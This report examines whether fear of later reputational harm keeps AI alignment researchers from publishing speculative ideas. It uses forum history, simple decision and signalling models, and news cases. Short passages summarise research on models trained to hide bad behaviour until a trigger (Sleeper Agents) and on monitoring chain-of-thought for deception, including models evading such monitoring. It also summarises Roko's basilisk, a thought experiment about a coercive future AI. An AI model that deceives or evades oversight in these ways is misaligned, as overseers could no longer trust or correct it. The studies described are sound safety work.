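# Reputational risk and the publication of speculative alignment ideas

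## What counts as a speculative alignment idea, and where are such ideas published?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence, including systems far more capable than any yet built, act in line with what people intend and value. Much of the field developed outside universities and journals, on blogs and discussion forums where researchers posted ideas long before testing them. Many of those posts are still online under the author's name or pseudonym, and anyone can search them. A researcher with an unfinished idea may therefore wonder how a hostile reader, an employer or a funder could interpret it in five or ten years, and may decide to keep it private.

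*AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, points out that alignment researchers share an aim more than a method. They often have to begin with conjecture, because the failures that worry them most require abilities that earlier AI systems mostly lacked, which left little to experiment on. One such failure is a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. As late as August 2023, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, described the field as choosing its directions "on the basis of philosophical arguments". Experiments are far more common now, but some basic questions are still unsettled. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, argues that researchers have under-examined what human values are and whose values an AI system should follow.

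A speculative alignment idea is a proposal, argument or forecast about making AI safe that its author has not yet tested or worked out. Calling an idea speculative describes how far the work has got, not whether the idea is strange or wrong.

### The venues and what they keep

The earliest discussions took place on mailing lists. One of them, SL4, started by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in the early 2000s, kept a web archive of its messages. In 2006 Yudkowsky and others started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he moved to a new community site, LessWrong. LessWrong was mainly about human reasoning, but Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his readers brought an interest in AI with them. According to LessWrong's FAQ, readers can find all of an author's posts and comments through the author's user page, and can sort a separate archive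 of the whole site by date or score.

Posts are harder to remove from this record than to add, because an author who deletes a post can't delete the copies others hold. When a user asked about backups, a LessWrong staff member promised that the team would not let the site's data get lost, and recommended the Internet Archive for anyone who wanted a full copy. Volunteers at StampyAI, an AI safety information project, maintain a program that copies alignment posts and papers into a dataset anyone can download.

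The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Pablo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces it to the Agent Foundations Forum, which dates from about 2015. When the beta version opened in July 2018, Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". Habryka (2018) announced the full launch that October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. The forum is semi-private only in that it restricts who can post. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post without review. The software copies every post and comment to LessWrong, where the public can read it. Outsiders' submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, while they wait for a decision.

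The same FAQ states that researchers should feel free to post anything they would mention to a colleague in their lab, and that the forum should become the "archive and library of the field". These aims are in tension, since people speak loosely to colleagues partly because nobody is keeping a record.

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and counts AI among its main concerns. Its posts stay online in much the same way, and its wiki shows dated revisions of each entry. Laboratories and research groups such as Anthropic and Redwood Research run their own blogs and decide which posts to publish and keep online. arXiv, where computer scientists post papers before or instead of peer review, keeps every version of a paper, and earlier versions remain readable even if the authors withdraw it.

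The best count of how much the field publishes in each of these places is rough and old. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 items from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). Theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to arXiv. If that still holds, the least tested ideas appear mostly where discussion is most informal.

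Speed explains some of the preference for online forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the AI magazine Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. The same article, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, also describes forum discussion as unusually detailed and quick. But the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for peer-reviewed alignment work, complain that online research often gets no deep review unless it is very popular.

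Formal papers also cite informal writing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, cites laboratory blog posts, a personal newsletter and a short entry from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

Several features of the forums affect how exposed an author is:

- Karma is the score that readers' votes give a post or comment. On LessWrong, votes from users with more karma count for more, and a user's own karma is the sum over everything they have written there.
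- Comments stay beneath the post, so the objections an idea met in its first week remain as easy to find as the idea.
- Quick takes, formerly "shortform", are short informal posts. In practice they are comments under a page that belongs to one author, such as *tmeanen's Shortform* (2024), and they also show up in site-wide listings. The developer who wrote *Shortform Beta Launch*, LessWrong's 2019 announcement of the feature, wanted a place to brainstorm without worrying whether the content was good enough.
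- An epistemic status is a note at the head of a post about how confident the author is and how much work went in. The examples in *Epistemic status*, an EA Forum explainer, range from a confession of "highly motivated reasoning" to an estimate of 40 hours spent on research and writing.

The writer Devon Zuegel says in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* that she began adding epistemic statuses as a trick to publish half-baked ideas she would not otherwise have felt comfortable sharing. This is only one person's account, and it is not about alignment, but it suggests that discomfort keeps some ideas from being published and that a small change in format can overcome it.

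### Two posts that became research programmes

On 3 August 2022 Tamera Lanham posted *Externalized reasoning oversight* on LessWrong. It proposed making a language model reason step by step in readable text and checking that text for deception or power-seeking. This would require tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer, models that pass those tests, and a way to oversee what the models write. Lanham had only begun work on the tests and described those so far as nowhere near foolproof. One commenter gave the proposal about a 10% chance of working. Another warned that rewarding a model for correct conclusions would make its reasoning drift away from ordinary human language.

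In July 2023 Lanham announced follow-up work on measuring how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. Two years later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to track whether people can still monitor their models' written reasoning. The paper, with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute among others, cites the 2023 research and lists drift away from readable language as a threat. The programme is still active, though its future is in some doubt. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicit training can improve monitorability, but also that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

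The post stated the safety case early, in a form that others could criticise, but it deserves only part of the credit for this. Step-by-step prompting already existed, and a commenter from the research organisation Ought told Lanham that his own group was making a similar bet.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post dated 8 August 2023, proposed deliberately building AI models with a known failure, much as biologists study a disease in laboratory mice, to learn what causes the failure and which safety techniques remove it. The post called it surprising that almost no one was working on this. In a later review comment, a reader judged that this class of experiment had proved very fruitful and valued the post for explaining the research plan behind papers such as *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appeared.

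Both posts are easy to find because they succeeded. Their histories show that a speculative post can start a research programme, but this selection effect means they cannot show how often one does.

### Silence, and when it counts as deterrence

Reputational risk is the chance that a text makes others think less of its author, affecting the author's job, funding or influence. Self-censorship is withholding or softening something one believes is worth saying because of how others may react. A chilling effect is a reduction in legitimate speech caused by fear of consequences rather than by a ban.

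Researchers often don't publish for other reasons. *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor*, by johnswentworth, describes writers who have a good idea, look for evidence, get absorbed in the research and never publish. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in a 2023 LessWrong post that safety researchers outside academia said they didn't publish in academic venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

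Employers also withhold some work. Tan (2026), in a quick take, guessed that laboratories hold alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal how they make their models more capable. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that expecting a refusal affected which projects people started. The reputation at risk in that kind of review is mainly the company's.

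Information hazards are true or useful ideas that could do harm if they spread. Lanham's 2022 post is a small example. Lanham put the detailed test ideas in a separate document behind a simple puzzle, so that human readers could still get in but automated programs would not collect the ideas for the training data of future models.

A writer who keeps checking one more source may care about accuracy, dread embarrassment, or both. Because motives can mix in this way, this report counts an idea as deterred only if its author would have published it had they not feared later use, meaning that someone would cite the old text against them months or years afterwards. An idea does not count if its author was afraid but would have run out of time anyway. Nor does it count if the author published a more cautious version, although that is self-censorship. An idea shared only in a private document or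 a chat with colleagues does count if fear of later use kept it there, even though the colleagues may have made good use of it.

This definition is hard to apply because it depends on something that did not happen. Suppose that researchers publish *P* ideas in a year and that fear of later use keeps back another *D*. The share deterred is *D* / (*P* + *D*), but an outsider can see only *P*. Kirchner and colleagues found that the yearly number of alignment articles rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. If *P* is 400, *D* could be zero, or it could be 400, which would mean that fear suppressed half of the ideas. Their graph would look the same either way, so growth in output is not evidence that people feel free to write.

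Some unpublished ideas survive as drafts on LessWrong, which moderators can open but almost never do. However, a draft does not record why its author abandoned it, and some ideas are dismissed before anyone drafts them. Researchers who want to estimate *D* can ask people directly, but this relies on accurate memory and honest answers, and it misses anyone who has left the field. They can also look for changes in what people write when reputational risk changes.

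### Criticism now and quotation later

The fear of posting takes at least two forms, though people often speak of it as one. The first is fear of immediate criticism from peers, who may vote a post down or explain in the comments why the idea cannot work. The second is fear that someone hostile will use the post later.

Present criticism arrives within days. It usually comes from people who know the context, and the author can answer it, as Lanham did in the thread below the 2022 post. It can also improve the work. Later use may come from a stranger, after the author has changed their mind or their job, and the stranger need not include the surrounding discussion. Outsiders do read LessWrong, whose guide for new users mentions that major news articles link to the site "somewhat regularly". The Transformer article criticizes the site for having endorsed unsubstantiated claims in the past,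 such as the claim that AIs will be "rational agents". This isn't strictly later use, because the article criticizes a community and names no individual author, but an outsider could as easily pick out one person's post.

A remedy for the first fear may do little for the second. *How would you want to consume shortform posts*, a LessWrong discussion, mentions that some people want a low-visibility place to write without others immediately judging them. A quick take can offer that for a week or so, but afterwards it is as searchable as anything else on the site. A fair-minded peer can use an epistemic status to judge how much weight to put on a post, but the status sits at the top, and anyone who copies a sentence from the middle can leave it out.

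The distinction also affects what a survey can establish. A researcher who agrees that they "hold back because of how people might react" could be worried about comments in the days after posting or about a newspaper profile years later. Only the second worry depends on the record being permanent, because people could still post critical comments on a forum that deleted everything after a month.

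## How can fear for one's reputation keep an idea unpublished?

A researcher deciding whether to post a speculative idea has to compare benefits that mostly arrive soon with a loss that may come years later, or never. It helps to write the comparison as a sum. The author publishes when

*b* + *q*·*r* − (1 − *q*)·*w* − *d*·*L*

is positive. The terms are:

- *b*: the immediate benefit to the author, such as useful comments
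- *q*: the chance that the idea holds up
- *r*: the author's gain if it does
- *w*: the author's loss if it does not, for example because colleagues lose some confidence in them
- *d*: the chance of later use
- *L*: the author's loss if that happens

Fear of criticism from peers is mostly included in *w*, and fear of later use in *d*·*L*. Strictly speaking, fear of later use deters publication when the terms before *d*·*L* add up to more than zero but less than *d*·*L*. If they add up to less than zero, the author would have kept the idea private anyway. No one has measured these quantities for alignment researchers, and few authors would do the arithmetic, so the sum is mainly useful for seeing which changes make an author less likely to publish.

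### Why the length of a career matters

Suppose that in any one year there is a chance *h* that someone uses the post against its author. The author gets through one year unharmed with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of at least one later use is therefore

*d* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

and it keeps rising for as long as the post stays searchable and the author has a reputation to lose.

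Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 2, *q* = 0.1, *r* = 20, *w* = 1, *L* = 10 and *h* = 2%. Without counting later use, the author is ahead by 2 + 2 − 0.9 = 3.1. The effect of later use depends on how many years remain in the author's career.

| Years ahead (*T*) | Chance of later use (*d*) | Author's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10% | about +2.1 |
| 10 | about 18% | about +1.3 |
| 20 | about 33% | about −0.2 |
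| 40 | about 55% | about −2.4 |

The sum crosses zero at about 18 years. Someone who plans to retire in five years would publish an idea with a 10% chance of being right, but someone just starting out would keep the same idea private.

Small changes to the example's assumptions can reverse this result. People usually care less about distant losses than near ones. An author who discounts future losses by 5% a year would publish this idea no matter how long their career, because the expected loss from later use never exceeds about 2.9. The example also holds *r* fixed, but a longer career gives an author more time to collect credit for a good idea. Raising *r* from 20 to 23 brings the 20-year sum back above zero. However, *h* may rise as an author becomes prominent, since opponents have more reason to search the old posts of someone who runs a laboratory or advises a government.

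Job security should have the opposite effect, by lowering *L*. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines and found that after getting tenure they increasingly produced novel, high-risk work but wrote fewer highly cited papers. This fits the sum, but tenure also changes other things, such as how much a professor needs to publish. Alignment researchers at companies and non-profits also don't have tenure.

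The sum leaves out the benefit to other researchers. Anyone could build on Lanham's 2022 post about overseeing a model's written reasoning without giving Lanham anything in return, so the writer of such a post has no selfish reason to count that benefit. If other people would gain 5 from the idea in the example, publishing it would be worth about +4.8 overall across a 20-year career, but the author would still not publish it. The missing term can also be negative, as with an information hazard or a bad idea that wastes a lot of readers' time.

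### What readers infer from the act of posting

Economists have tried to explain where a loss like *L* comes from and why people who have said nothing wrong can suffer it.

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), Glenn Loury, then at Boston University, starts from the fact that audiences often ask what type of person would say such a thing. He was writing about political correctness, and his argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also the people who most want to stay in good standing there. The second is that the community has an established practice of excluding those who speak offensively. A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker should then treat an offensive remark as evidence that the speaker doesn't share the community's values, because people who do share them had more to lose by making it. Faithful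 members foresee this and keep quiet, which makes the inference more accurate.

A second illustrative example shows how fear for one's reputation can reinforce itself. Suppose half of all researchers are careful and half are reckless, and readers can't tell which is which. If 50% of the careful and 80% of the reckless post speculation, then out of every 100 researchers, 25 are careful posters and 40 are reckless ones. A reader should therefore think there is a 38% chance (25/65) that the author of a speculative post is careful. Now suppose the careful researchers get nervous and only 20% of them post. That chance falls to 20% (10/50), while the chance that a silent researcher is careful rises from 71% to 80%. Posting now hurts a careful researcher's reputation more than it did before, even though nobody has become less careful, and some of those who still post may stop as well.

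The spiral depends on reckless authors being harder to deter than careful ones. If both groups cut back in the same proportion, with reckless authors going from 80% to 32%, the probability that a poster is careful would stay at 38%. The spiral also depends on speculation already being more common among reckless authors, and it isn't clear that this is true in alignment. Lanham's post is an example of careful speculation, since it was open about how poorly the first tests worked.

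Loury describes a similar process at American universities in the 1980s, when students demanded that their universities sell shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Presidents who strongly opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help had the most to lose from looking like obstructionists, so they gave in early. Those who kept objecting were increasingly people with little record of supporting progressive causes, and objecting became an accurate sign of not caring. Loury offers no counts to support this interpretation. If he is right, public agreement is weaker evidence of what people think than it seems. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, he warns that apparent consensus can "lose its epistemic meaning". Forum readers who see few objections to a popular research plan may not be able to tell whether few people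 have any.

Loury thinks authors who explain themselves usually fail to reassure their audience, because the people who ask an audience to believe that their values are sound are disproportionately people whose values are in doubt. His example is the phrase "some of my best friends are". An epistemic status may avoid this problem, since it describes the author's confidence and doesn't ask readers to trust the author's character. If careful authors include an epistemic status more often than reckless authors do, including one should count in an author's favour.

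### Losing reputation while being right

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) presents a formal model, which Loury did not. A decision maker needs to know whether the true state of the world is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. An adviser has a private signal that is right more often than not. The adviser may be good, and want what the decision maker wants, or biased, and always want the decision maker to lean towards 1. After the decision, everyone learns the true state, the decision maker revises their opinion of the adviser, and the two repeat the process once with a new question.

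As long as the advice carries any information, biased advisers say 1 more often than good ones do, so saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even when 1 turns out to be correct. Suppose an adviser's signal is right 75% of the time, the decision maker thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be good, good advisers report honestly, and biased advisers always say 1. Morris's formulas then imply that the adviser's probability of being good, as the decision maker sees it, falls to 43% after saying 1 and being right, and to 20% after saying 1 and being wrong. Similarly, later vindication may not fully repair the reputation of a researcher who publishes an unpopular idea.

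In Morris's model, a good adviser who cares only about good decisions, not status, may still hide what they know because they want the decision maker to believe them next time. If the later decision matters enough more than the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information. A researcher could similarly hold back an odd post so that a laboratory or a government will still listen when something more important comes up.

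Judging advisers on their past advice can also help the decision maker. Biased advisers behave better when they have a reputation to protect, and the decision maker may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

The model applies only if readers suspect a bias in one known direction and the adviser cannot prove the information. Speculative alignment ideas usually meet the second condition because they rest on judgement rather than a finished experiment. The first may hold only for some arguments. When an employee of an AI company argues that a certain risk is small, readers may suspect a commercial motive. If readers suspect biases in both directions equally, honest advice is still possible in Morris's two-state set-up, though he expects that messages would cluster in the middle if there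 were more possible answers.

### Staying close to what people expect

An author can worry about looking foolish even when nobody doubts their motives. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who wants only to appear well informed. The expert doesn't know their own ability, but gets a signal whose quality depends on it and then sends a report. An evaluator later sees the truth, compares it with the report and updates their estimate of the expert's ability.

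Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, this check cannot keep experts completely honest in equilibrium, except in special cases. In their main examples, experts are tempted to shade their reports towards what everyone already believed, because an extreme claim suggests that the expert had a poor signal.

The simplest version, with two states and two signals, allows honest reporting when people are unsure enough. If experts' signals are right 75% of the time on average, honest reporting is possible only when the evaluator's initial confidence in each state is between 25% and 75%. Suppose everybody is 90% sure that some approach to alignment will fail. An expert whose evidence points the other way should still think failure 75% likely. Reporting that evidence would probably make the expert look wrong, so the expert prefers to agree with the majority, and other people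 never learn that the contrary evidence exists.

Experts who know how able they are may also have a reputational reason to exaggerate, because more able people tend to hold more extreme beliefs and a bold claim can suggest ability. The model therefore does not predict that every ambitious researcher will sound cautious.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the basic idea with 94 participants at Bocconi University. Reporters drew a ball from one of two urns. Each ball had a coloured shell around a hidden coloured core. In the first urn the shell always matched the core, while in the second the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Evaluators saw the reporter's message about the shell, then the core, and judged how likely it was that the ball came from the first urn. Reporters earned more when evaluators judged this more likely.

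When 80% of the cores were blue, reporters chose to be truthful 37% of the time, compared with 49% when only 60% were blue. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but about half the choices were untruthful even in the second case, where telling the truth paid very slightly more. About 30% of reporters mostly told the truth in both cases, even though it cost them money in the first. An experiment with balls in an urn is very different from alignment research, so it is better evidence that the incentive affects people than of how strongly it would affect researchers.

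Speculative alignment ideas may be a hard case for this kind of reputation. Meloso and colleagues explain that if evaluators never saw the core, reporters would always want to name the more likely colour. Claims about AI systems far more capable than today's are in a similar position for years, because readers form an opinion of the author long before anyone can check the claim.

The adviser in Morris's model and the expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's must say something, so these models explain softened or distorted ideas better than unpublished ones. An author who dislikes the risk of the honest version and finds the safe version too dull to be worth writing may drop the idea altogether. This seems plausible, but neither model includes it.

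### Readers and authors who may not fit the models

Some readers judge authors by their best idea. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compares original thinkers to a box that produces scientific hypotheses. He thinks the box would be well worth having even if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true, because people could test them and discard the false ones. Physicists used Isaac Newton's theory of gravity and ignored the codes he looked for in the Bible. If most readers thought like this, *w* and *L* would be close to zero and *r* would be large, so authors could post half-formed ideas with little to fear.

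The first commenter on the post had once followed this advice and regretted it. The commenter argued that communities such as AI safety build on conclusions they don't re-examine each time, so they need some way to decide whose agreement counts. But the commenter thought honest people should not lose their place over mistaken hypotheses, and worried more about thinkers who manipulate their audience. In November 2020, 21 months after posting the comment, the commenter added that they would no longer write it that way. An outside blog had just cited the old version again as a reason to avoid someone it discussed.

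Tolerant peers may not be enough, because other people are reading too. Loury points out that a speaker with several audiences has to think about how a remark made in one setting will sound in another. On a public forum, *r* may depend mostly on peers who enjoy original ideas, while *L* depends on a journalist or a hiring committee with different tastes.

Authors also differ in what they want. Someone who cares far more about preventing an AI catastrophe than about their own standing has a smaller *L*, and may count the benefit to other researchers as their own. This should make them more willing to publish, unless they are saving their credibility for a later argument, as Morris's adviser does. Morris notes that honest advice becomes more likely when the good adviser also values telling the truth for its own sake, and the consistently truthful reporters at Bocconi may have had this motive.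 However, a dislike of lying does less to prevent silence, since a researcher can leave a draft unposted without saying anything false.

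## Has early or exploratory writing been used against AI safety researchers?

Yes, but the known cases are few, and none shows a researcher losing a job because of a speculative alignment idea. Critics have brought up old estimates, essays and interviews in arguments over a government appointment and who should control AI. When people in the field did lose positions, other factors seem to have mattered more than speculation.

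### A forum post that outlived its deletion

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument now known as Roko's basilisk. Suppose a future superintelligent AI aims to do as much good as possible, and more people die the longer it takes to build. It might have a reason to punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to build it, because people who foresee the punishment may start helping now. If this were right, just reading the argument would put the reader at risk. The argument relies on some doubtful assumptions, such as that the AI would carry out the threat once it existed, when punishing anyone could no longer make it arrive sooner.

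Yudkowsky attacked the post in the comments, deleted it and banned discussion of it for about five years. Copies survived elsewhere, and the ban gave people another reason to look for them. In 2014 David Auerbach retold the story in the online magazine Slate as *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. Celebrity news outlets covered it in 2018 because Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had both made the same joke about it. Many people who retold the story treated the basilisk as a sign of what LessWrong's members were like, although few members seem to have believed it.

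Most of the embarrassment fell on people other than Roko, who had written the post under his real first name. Later in 2010, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind it. Yudkowsky replied to the press coverage in 2014. He said he had never thought the argument worked, and had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would put it on a public website. He also accepted that he had handled the matter badly. People kept retelling the story after his reply, but it is hard to say how much this harmed him. A book he co-wrote about the danger of AI was a bestseller in 2025.

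An ordinary alignment post is unlikely to have the same history, because few are as frightening and moderators ban almost none. The episode is better evidence about remedies, since neither deleting the text nor explaining it stopped people from using it later.

### An estimate of doom and a government appointment

Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. On a podcast in 2023, he put the chance that AI would end in doom at about 50/50. He was more specific in a LessWrong post that April. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that redraws his numbers as diagrams, lists a 22% probability of an AI takeover, including 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build themselves. Christiano also gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within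 ten years of building powerful AI. The podcast figure is close to this broader one, but someone who hears only "50/50" could easily take it as the chance that AI kills everyone.

About a year later, the US Department of Commerce wanted Christiano for its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in careful measurement. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported in *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* that NIST employees had threatened to resign.

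The employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves priority, could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism was unpopular at the time, partly because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted of fraud. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, did not say whether they worked at NIST, and cited nothing that Christiano had written. The closest thing to a complaint about speculation in the story came from Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, but said he understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks".

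Christiano's appointment went ahead in April 2024, when the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him head of AI safety. News coverage then brought up his old 50/50 estimate from the podcast. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted it and identified him as the member of the new team whom people had called a former AI doomer. Some coverage also attributed the reported revolt to his views on doom, although VentureBeat's sources had complained about effective altruism.

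VentureBeat asked Christiano for comment but published its story without one. Whether he lost the goodwill of his new colleagues as a result is unknown. The case is mildly reassuring for a researcher deciding whether to publish a similar estimate, since Christiano's was easy to find and he got the job anyway. However, he was among the most respected people in his field and the Commerce Secretary reportedly chose him directly, advantages that an applicant for a junior post would not have had.

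### September 2026: private odds reach a mass audience

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction, which they call p(doom), and that answers of 10%, 20% or more are common. Many researchers had shared their estimates for years with readers who knew how rough such numbers were, but within days the estimates reached a much wider audience.

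Coxon is the closest example in recent news of an ordinary employee in this position, but his critics were reacting to a post he had just written rather than to earlier writing. He had also worked on making models more capable, not on alignment.

The reaction soon spread to other people who had warned about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon's resignation. Johnston also describes critics "searching for other reputational vulnerabilities". He traces much of the activity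 to accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House, though some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to either.

Johnston is openly hostile to the campaign he describes, and he picked the accounts because they took part in it. His data are therefore more useful for studying the timing and themes of such attacks than for estimating how common they are. The themes he names are mostly about politics and affiliation, and none is about a researcher's early technical ideas. However, he was not looking for old texts in particular, and a tweet about a "doomer cult" might well quote one.

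Two long articles from the same month use the past more deliberately. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan begins with Coxon's resignation and argues that readers cannot judge the warning without understanding the people who make it. He then recounts about 25 years of the online community around LessWrong. Early on, he introduces Raymond Arnold, who announced the Alignment Forum's beta in 2018. Duncan quotes Arnold's description of himself as a "village priest" and reports that by 2025 Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. Both details support a comparison between the community and a religion. On a forum, others could dispute Arnold's estimate as a forecast, but the essay uses it mainly to show what kind of person he is.

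This is close to the inference that Loury described, in which an audience asks what type of person would say such a thing. The inference is sometimes reasonable. Nobody can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe this decade, so a non-expert reader has some reason to ask how reliable the people making the claim have been. But a community's odd customs are weak evidence of its members' reliability. A better test is whether their past claims came true, which people on both sides of the dispute over Yudkowsky's early forecasts have tried to check.

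Foundation for Freedom Online, a US group that campaigns against what it sees as a censorship industry, criticizes named individuals in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that people who once policed social media are now trying to police AI. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in May 2023 joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for public participation in setting AI rules. Two years earlier, he had sent Facebook's Oversight Board a submission about Donald Trump's suspended account.

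The Foundation for Freedom Online itself says that Ovadya's submission outlined alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's Facebook account. Facebook could delay his posts by seven days, limit how often he posted, ask experts to review posts, or switch off comments and sharing. It could also require people to watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing a rule-breaking post. The foundation calls this a model of political censorship and says that Ovadya had lobbied for the censorship of Trump.

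The submission was five years old by then and was about social media, not alignment. But like many speculative alignment posts, it listed possible measures so that others could compare them. A hostile reader can pick the least popular measure on such a list and present it as what the author wanted. The foundation's reading has some basis, because Ovadya was advising a body that could act on his suggestions, but it leaves out that some of them were milder than the ban already in force. Ovadya is not known to have lost any position because of the article.

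The same article's summary mentions that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, which has no obvious bearing on whether METR tests AI models well. Researchers who keep their alignment ideas to themselves could still be attacked in this way for their writing on other subjects.

The attention also helped some of the people whose beliefs it exposed. According to Duncan, more than two dozen members of Congress responded to Coxon's post by saying something needed to be done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that week that he put the odds of AI killing all humans within a decade above one in ten. A researcher who wants governments to act may gain influence when such an estimate becomes public, even as strangers call them a doomer.

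### Dario Amodei's old remarks

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Madison Mills's story about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. *Scoop* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand over some authority, and that executives at rival companies were objecting. Mills used several kinds of material, some older than others, to show where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood.

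| Source | Age when used | What Mills took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic product vision slide | several years | a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box" |
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | 2 years | AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans |
| Interview, November 2024 | 2 years | AI systems might lead scientific research and give orders to humans |
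| *New York Times* interview, February 2026 | 9 months | society should want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI |
| CBS interview, February 2026 | 9 months | democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first |

The passage from the essay is the most clearly speculative of these. Amodei was guessing how an economy might work once AI did most of the labour, and this was one of several possibilities he raised. Mills called it one possible future economy, included his point that the AI systems' judgement could derive from human values, and elsewhere quoted him as saying that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge. But the headline was about "surrendering human free will", a phrase that appears in none of the remarks she quoted. Someone who saw only the headline would miss Amodei's caveats.

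The slide differs in that Anthropic had never published it. It came out during litigation, and Mills does not say who wrote it. An author is less exposed when an idea stays in a company document than when it is posted, but a court case can make the document public without the surrounding discussion.

Amodei answered on the same day. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he said he opposed handing government over to AI but had mixed views about automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), printed his denial in full and said it did not address his previous remarks.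 It then reprinted two of those remarks, along with a line that Hubinger had written in September, so Amodei's reply had given the press a reason to repeat the quotations.

Amodei kept his job. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading a week earlier, fell below their first-day price on the day he replied. Mills mentions the drop only as background, and nothing shows that the story caused it.

His case is better evidence about chief executives than about researchers. He runs a company that may build the systems he was describing, so the public has good reason to look up what he has said about them, and some of the remarks were less than a year old. He could also count on newspapers around the world to print his answer. A researcher with the same two-year-old essay would attract much less interest and probably have more trouble getting a correction to the people who had read the attack.

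### When something else did the damage

The best-known use of an old text against someone in the field involves Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience. In 1996 he sent an email to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology. In it he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023, Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, so he published the email himself with an apology.

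Oxford University, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, condemned the email and opened an investigation. He later reported that the university had accepted his apology as sincere and had not found him to be racist. The institute closed in April 2024, and Bostrom left Oxford. Its staff blamed a long conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring in 2020, well before the email resurfaced. The scandal can't have helped, but no one outside the university can say how much it contributed to the closure.

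People objected to Bostrom's email mainly because it was offensive, not because it was early or exploratory. It is therefore poor evidence that speculating about AI is dangerous to an author, but good evidence that opponents sometimes search decades-old mailing lists and are more likely to do so once a member is famous. The search Bostrom heard about was for embarrassing material on the list's members in general, so it could also have turned up a strange technical idea.

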